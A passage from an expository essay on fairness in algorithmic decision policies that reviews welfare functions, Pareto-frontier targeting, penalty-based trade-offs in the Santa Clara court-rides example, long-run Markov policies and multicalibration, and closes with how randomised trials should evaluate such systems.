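At q = 1 this is the utilitarian average. As q falls, low values of s count for more, and as q goes to minus infinity, only the worst-off person or group counts. Suppose one policy leaves two equal groups at 4 and 16, and another leaves both at 9. The first has the higher average, 10 against 9. At q = 0.5 the two policies tie, since (½ × 2 + ½ × 4)² = 9, and at any lower q the equal policy scores higher.

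Cousins points out that the extreme rule favours any transfer to someone worse off, no matter how much is lost. It would take $100 from a slightly richer person to give $1 to the poorest.

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, used such functions, with q between 0 and 1, to train models. The developer minimises prediction error subject to a floor, τ, on welfare:

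minimise error subject to: average of bᵢ^q ≥ τ

where bᵢ is person i's benefit from the prediction. This resists levelling down. Their example compares a model that gives five people benefits of 0.8 each with one that gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A measure of equality prefers the first, but their welfare function prefers the second, in which one person loses slightly and four gain.

The weak point is the definition of benefit. In the researchers' test on COMPAS records, a person received 0 for an undeserved unfavourable prediction, 1 for a correct prediction and 1.5 for an undeserved favourable one. By that measure, a borrower who gets a loan and defaults benefits more than anyone else. Welfare is highest when the model approves everybody, and only the accuracy objective discourages that. As the researchers raised the welfare floor on COMPAS, accuracy fell and the gaps in error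 rates between groups closed, until nearly everyone received the favourable prediction.

The method does not require this definition. Heidari and colleagues note that benefit can depend on other information about the person, so a lender could use an estimate of how the loan affects the borrower's finances. But the lender would have to get that estimate elsewhere, because the paper's two tests, on COMPAS and on crime data from US communities, were both retrospective.

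### The fairest policy on the Pareto frontier

An experiment can supply the missing estimates. Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, define each group's welfare as the total treatment effect on the members whom a policy selects, divided by the size of the group. They then look for policies on the Pareto frontier, where neither group can gain unless the other loses. To trace the frontier, they maximise

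v × (welfare of group 1) + (1 − v) × (welfare of group 0)

for every weight v between 0 and 1. From the policies this produces, they choose the one that is least unfair by whatever measure the policymaker prefers. Helping nobody would make most gaps zero, but it isn't on the frontier, so the method never chooses it.

They applied the method to 335 finalists for a North American programme that trained students to start companies. About a quarter of the finalists were women. Using records of who had taken part and who later worked in the start-up, they estimated the results of different rules for filling at most 150 places:

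| Rule | Women who would work in the start-up | Men who would |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise total welfare | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| Ignore gender, and benefit women at least as much as men | 33.1% | 26.5% |
| Smallest gap in selection rates on the frontier | 43.3% | 20.8% |

The second rule is worse than the first for both women and men, so a conventional constraint again produced a dominated policy. The third rule helps women most, but on these figures about 11 fewer of the 335 finalists would end up working in the start-up than under the first rule.

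The choice of fairness measure determines v without anyone discussing it, though Viviano and Bradic consider it an advantage that nobody has to defend a choice of v. The third rule implied a weight of 0.92 on women's welfare, while another measure, based on whether one group would envy the other's treatment, implied 0.38. The method also ranks policies on the frontier by fairness alone, so it would select a policy that causes a large loss for one group if that policy scored even slightly better on the measure.

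This evidence is retrospective and includes a simulation based on the same data. It assumes that, among finalists with the same recorded characteristics, selection for the programme was unrelated to who would have succeeded anyway. The percentages are also rough, because the data include fewer than 90 women.

### Asking people which outcomes they prefer

Policymakers could instead say how much fairness they would trade for better results. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, write the trade into the objective. Their example is a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, that could offer clients free rides to court. People who miss a court date risk arrest and jail. The office would maximise

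average value of outcomes − Σ λ × |average spending on a group − average spending overall|

where the sum runs over groups and total spending has to stay within a budget. The value of an outcome can differ between people. For example, the office might give more weight to clients who often encounter the police, because an open warrant is more likely to put them in jail.

The number λ sets how much benefit the office will give up to narrow a spending gap. If the office values only court appearances and sets λ at 0.004, it will accept 4 fewer appearances per 1,000 clients to bring one group's average spending a dollar closer to the overall average. An ordinary computer can solve a problem with 1,000 types of client and ten groups in a second or two.

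The researchers gave no client a ride in any of this work. They first used records of 22,283 cases to calculate how money would be spent without the penalty. Vietnamese clients tend to live further from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. With a budget of about $80,000, a rule that bought the most appearances per dollar would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. In a separate simulation with a budget of $5 per person, one version of the method spent $3.36 less than average on Vietnamese clients without the penalty and $2.21 less with λ at 0.004.

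Equal spending is also a formal criterion, and it doesn't guarantee equal help. If rides for one group cost twice as much, that group gets half as many rides for the same money. The advantage of this approach is that the office can see what it gives up to equalize spending and can choose a different criterion, such as equal numbers of rides or equal benefits.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues surveyed 136 Americans about a hypothetical place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents lived further from court. They showed respondents how many people would avoid jail under different ways of dividing rides to court. Most respondents accepted fewer court appearances overall so that Black clients would get more rides. Democrats and Republicans both chose to give Black clients about half the rides on average, but opinions varied widely within each party. A rule requiring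 exact parity would therefore match the average preference but not what many respondents wanted.

### Aiming for a long-run state

The methods so far consider one round of decisions. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, choose a policy for the population it will eventually produce. They use a Markov chain, a model in which a person's next state depends only on the present one. If μ(x) is the share of a group in state x, and P(x, k) is the chance of moving from x to k under the policy, the population stops changing when

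μ(k) = Σ μ(x) P(x, k)

The designer looks for a policy that keeps profit above a minimum and leads to a long-run population distribution that meets a target, such as equal credit scores in both groups. If people can eventually get from any state to any other, and the Markov chain describing their moves doesn't follow a fixed cycle, the population will converge to that distribution from any starting point.

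Take a simple version with two states, qualified and unqualified. A lender can tell them apart and approves everyone who is qualified, and 90% of those people stay qualified. It wants 75% of each group to be qualified in the long run:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified person becomes qualified after approval / refusal | 50% / 20% | 30% / 10% |
| Long-run share qualified if the lender refuses all unqualified people | 67% | 50% |
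| Share of unqualified people it must approve to reach 75% | one-third | all |

The lender reaches equality only by keeping its false positive rates permanently unequal, at 33% and 100%. An auditor who checked equalised odds would object every year to the policy that had closed the gap. The policy could also take decades to work. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to the target, so with five-year loans, about 8% of the original distance would remain after five rounds, or 25 years.

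The designer has to know the transition probabilities, and they have to stay the same. If approval actually led only 5% of unqualified people in group B to become qualified, approving all of them would lower the group's long-run qualified share to 33%, below the 50% it would reach if the lender refused them all. Rateike and colleagues chose this approach because the main alternative, reinforcement learning, needs repeated trials of different policies on real people. They tested their own approach in simulations.

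### One score for many objectives

A lender that changes its mind about α or λ would normally have to train a new model. Multicalibration offers a way to avoid this. It is a formal criterion that strengthens calibration within groups by requiring it in every group G in a large collection, including groups that overlap:

E[label | score = v, person in G] = v

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains why ordinary calibration isn't enough. A model that predicts the average for everyone is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling people apart. The redlining bank from earlier had a less extreme version of this fault. Suppose a quarter of a neighbourhood's residents have high incomes, and 90% of them would repay, compared with 50% of the rest. The overall rate is then 60%, so a score of 0.6 for everyone is calibrated for the neighbourhood, but it fails once the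 collection includes high-income residents as a group. To pass, the bank has to score them 0.9 and the others 0.5, so it can no longer hide the creditworthy applicants.

In 2022, Gopalan and colleagues proved that a suitably multicalibrated model is also an "omnipredictor". A decision-maker can use its scores for many different objectives and do about as well on each as the best rule in a chosen set. A bank and a charity, for example, could use the same model with different cutoffs. A bank that loses four times as much from a default as it gains from a repayment would approve people who score above 0.8. A charity that wanted to raise credit scores would approve those above two-thirds, on the earlier assumptions about repayment and default.

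Later theory covers a wider range of objectives. According to *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026), any set of objectives and decision rules has a corresponding set of tests, and a model that passes those tests is an omnipredictor for that set. *Panprediction* (2025) extends the idea to objectives that apply to particular subgroups, which matters to an agency that may later want to prioritize one subgroup.

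The guarantee requires a lot of data. As *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) points out, checking whether 30% of the people scored 0.3 have the label requires many people with that score, and multicalibration repeats the check in every group. Data and computing power therefore limit which groups a developer can include, and small groups are the most likely to be left out. Some of the methods that need the least data randomize their predictions, so two identical people can get different scores. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) treats this as a threat to trust and studies how to remove the randomness.

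These results are proven for the label that the score predicts. A score that is multicalibrated for medical spending still understates the illness of patients on whom hospitals spend less. Similarly, the chance that someone will repay a loan doesn't measure how much the loan would improve that person's life. A developer who wants to support many social goals with one model has to choose a label that is relevant to all of them, or build a separate score for the treatment effect.

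### Where the weights come from

Every method above needs someone to supply a number (δ, α, q or λ) or to choose a fairness measure that implies one. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials can't do this in advance, and Narayanan thinks Lindblom's argument has "enormous implications" for automated decisions. Lindblom held that people can't state how much they value one thing against another "except in terms of particular policies". An official may value security above freedom when giving up a little freedom adds a lot of security, but freedom above security when more freedom would be lost. Officials who disagree about values can still agree on a policy, and Lindblom thought this agreement was the practical test of a good policy.

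Human administrators can work like this because they don't have to write down an objective, but an algorithm's designer does. Narayanan warns that the choice of objective may fall to engineers, who have no authority to make it and may pick whatever is easiest to program. His example is organ transplants, where he says the move to algorithms prioritised maximising the benefit over other considerations, such as what patients deserve, with little public awareness or debate.

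Lindblom's objection is strongest against a designer who asks officials for a value of α before anyone has built a model. It is weaker against the Santa Clara survey, which asked people to choose between policies and showed them the consequences. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest showing policymakers a series of such choices and finding the λ that best fits their answers. λ then summarises choices about one programme rather than general values. Narayanan similarly proposes settling values while building and testing the model, so that people can see what each choice would do.

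The objection is still partly right, because a single λ weights every dollar of the spending gap equally. Someone might give up 4 appearances per 1,000 clients to close the first dollar of a large gap and none to close the last. A penalty that grows with the square of the gap could represent this preference, although it takes more computing. Answers given at one budget may also be wrong for another, so an agency should ask again when its circumstances change.

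Showing people a set of policies also leaves open which one to choose. Narayanan describes a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and a different group of co-authors, in which an algorithm for bail decisions could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They left the choice between these to judges and society. Stevenson and Mayson's survey on the harm of jail shows how one might begin to make that choice. But Narayanan cautions that it is hard to quantify the value of freedom in such exercises, and that they can hide their designers' values.

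Participatory design goes further by involving the people a system will affect in deciding what it should do. They may know of harms that officials would miss, but their influence depends on what they are allowed to decide. Amsterdam's Participation Council could influence the variables in Smart Check but not whether the experiment went ahead. A survey about λ has the same limit if respondents can't reject the system altogether. In the Santa Clara example, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that discouraging judges from issuing warrants for missed court dates might keep more people out of jail than any way of allocating the rides.

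### When the outcome model is wrong

A designer with good values can still do harm by misjudging the effects of a decision. Suppose the bank that wants to raise group A's mean credit score believes that a default lowers a borrower's score by 50 points, when the true figure is 150. It then expects even a borrower with a 50% chance of repaying to gain from a loan. If its limit on lost profit is 90 units or more, it lends to all 100 people and expects the mean score to rise by 30 points, but the mean falls by 6. A bank that cared only about profit would have raised it by 10.5.

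A tighter limit would have protected the borrowers. If the bank could give up only 15 units, it would have stopped at 50 loans, which happens to be the best policy for the group. So an institution that is unsure of its outcome model has a reason, besides the cost, to change its policy in small steps.

Wrong assumptions can easily enter, as the rides to court show. To calculate the spending gap, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues assumed for simplicity that everyone who gets a ride attends court. The estimated benefit of a ride then equals the client's risk of missing court, so the rule again targets risk, which did worse than random selection for the student-aid reminders. The assumption is probably too generous, since they cite earlier research in which untargeted ride offers may not have improved patients' attendance at medical appointments.

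An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal either mistake. Even if the bank predicted defaults perfectly, it could be wrong about how a default affects the borrower. The defender's office could likewise misjudge the effect of rides, even with perfect predictions of missed court dates. To find these mistakes, they would have to compare what happens to similar people who get different decisions.

### What a randomised evaluation would have to measure

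None of the studies behind these seven methods reports a live trial that used the method to make decisions about people. The work closest to practice is a system that Baumann and colleagues built with the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. It identifies people to contact about rental assistance, and Baumann reports in a 2025 thesis that it helps distribute the money more effectively. This is promising, but a trial would also have to check whether fewer tenants lost their homes.

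The evaluator should randomise the policy, so that some applicants face the old rule and others the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75% in the share of people who do well, a trial needs about 1,250 people in each arm. But two rules usually agree about most applicants. If the new rule changes the decision for one applicant in ten, and raises the share of those applicants who do well by 5 points, the average gain across all applicants is only half a point, and each arm needs about 130,000 people. Randomising only the applicants about whom the rules disagree would reduce the total needed to about 2,500, drawn from some 25,000 applicants.

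Finding out whether a gap between groups has narrowed is harder. Even with two groups of equal size, detecting a 5-point difference between their treatment effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a 5-point average effect. A trial sized to detect the average effect will therefore usually provide little evidence about fairness, as with the Colorado trial's results for Black children. An agency that adopts a policy to help a small group should recruit more of that group or run the trial for longer.

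The evaluator also has to choose outcomes that the system was not trained to raise. If YouTube selected videos using a model's estimate of quality, the estimated quality would rise whether or not viewers came to believe fewer falsehoods. For the rides, court attendance is a step towards the goal, but days spent in jail are a more direct measure of it. For a loan, the evaluator would need to follow applicants' debt, income and employment for several years, including applicants who were refused. The evaluator should report each group's results as well as the gap between them, so that readers can spot levelling down.

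A decision about one person can also affect others. A trial of a dropout score should randomise whole schools, because students compete for counsellors' time. Narayanan's example is scarce COVID-19 vaccines. Chen and colleagues argued in 2021 that giving them to the most socially active people would save far more lives than giving them to the oldest, because it would prevent infections in others. A trial that compared only vaccinated and unvaccinated individuals would not measure that benefit. The trial also couldn't settle whether a society owes protection to its frailest members first.

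Narayanan also considers the work of the people who oversee a system and hear appeals, which researchers have rarely tried to measure. A slightly more accurate model isn't worth having if staff can no longer explain its decisions and have to spend much longer on each complaint. The trial should therefore record staff time and include an arm that spends the same money on something simpler, such as more places in the programme.

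Agencies may dislike giving half their clients a policy that could turn out to be worse. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose adaptive experiments, which shift clients towards the options that seem to work as results arrive. In 2,000 simulated experiments with 1,000 clients each, their two main adaptive methods had smaller losses during the experiment than a standard randomised trial and also found better policies. Adding a preference for equal spending doesn't increase the number of clients their proofs require, because the agency can calculate spending without waiting for outcomes.

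Adaptive experiments suit a choice between rides and bus vouchers, where the office learns within weeks whether a client came to court. They work much less well for loans, because the outcome may take years and the lender would have to adapt to an early sign such as the first few payments, which is a proxy label with the problems described earlier. The usual statistical tests are also harder to apply to adaptively collected data. A fixed trial with a long follow-up is better for finding out whether a system improves people's lives at all.
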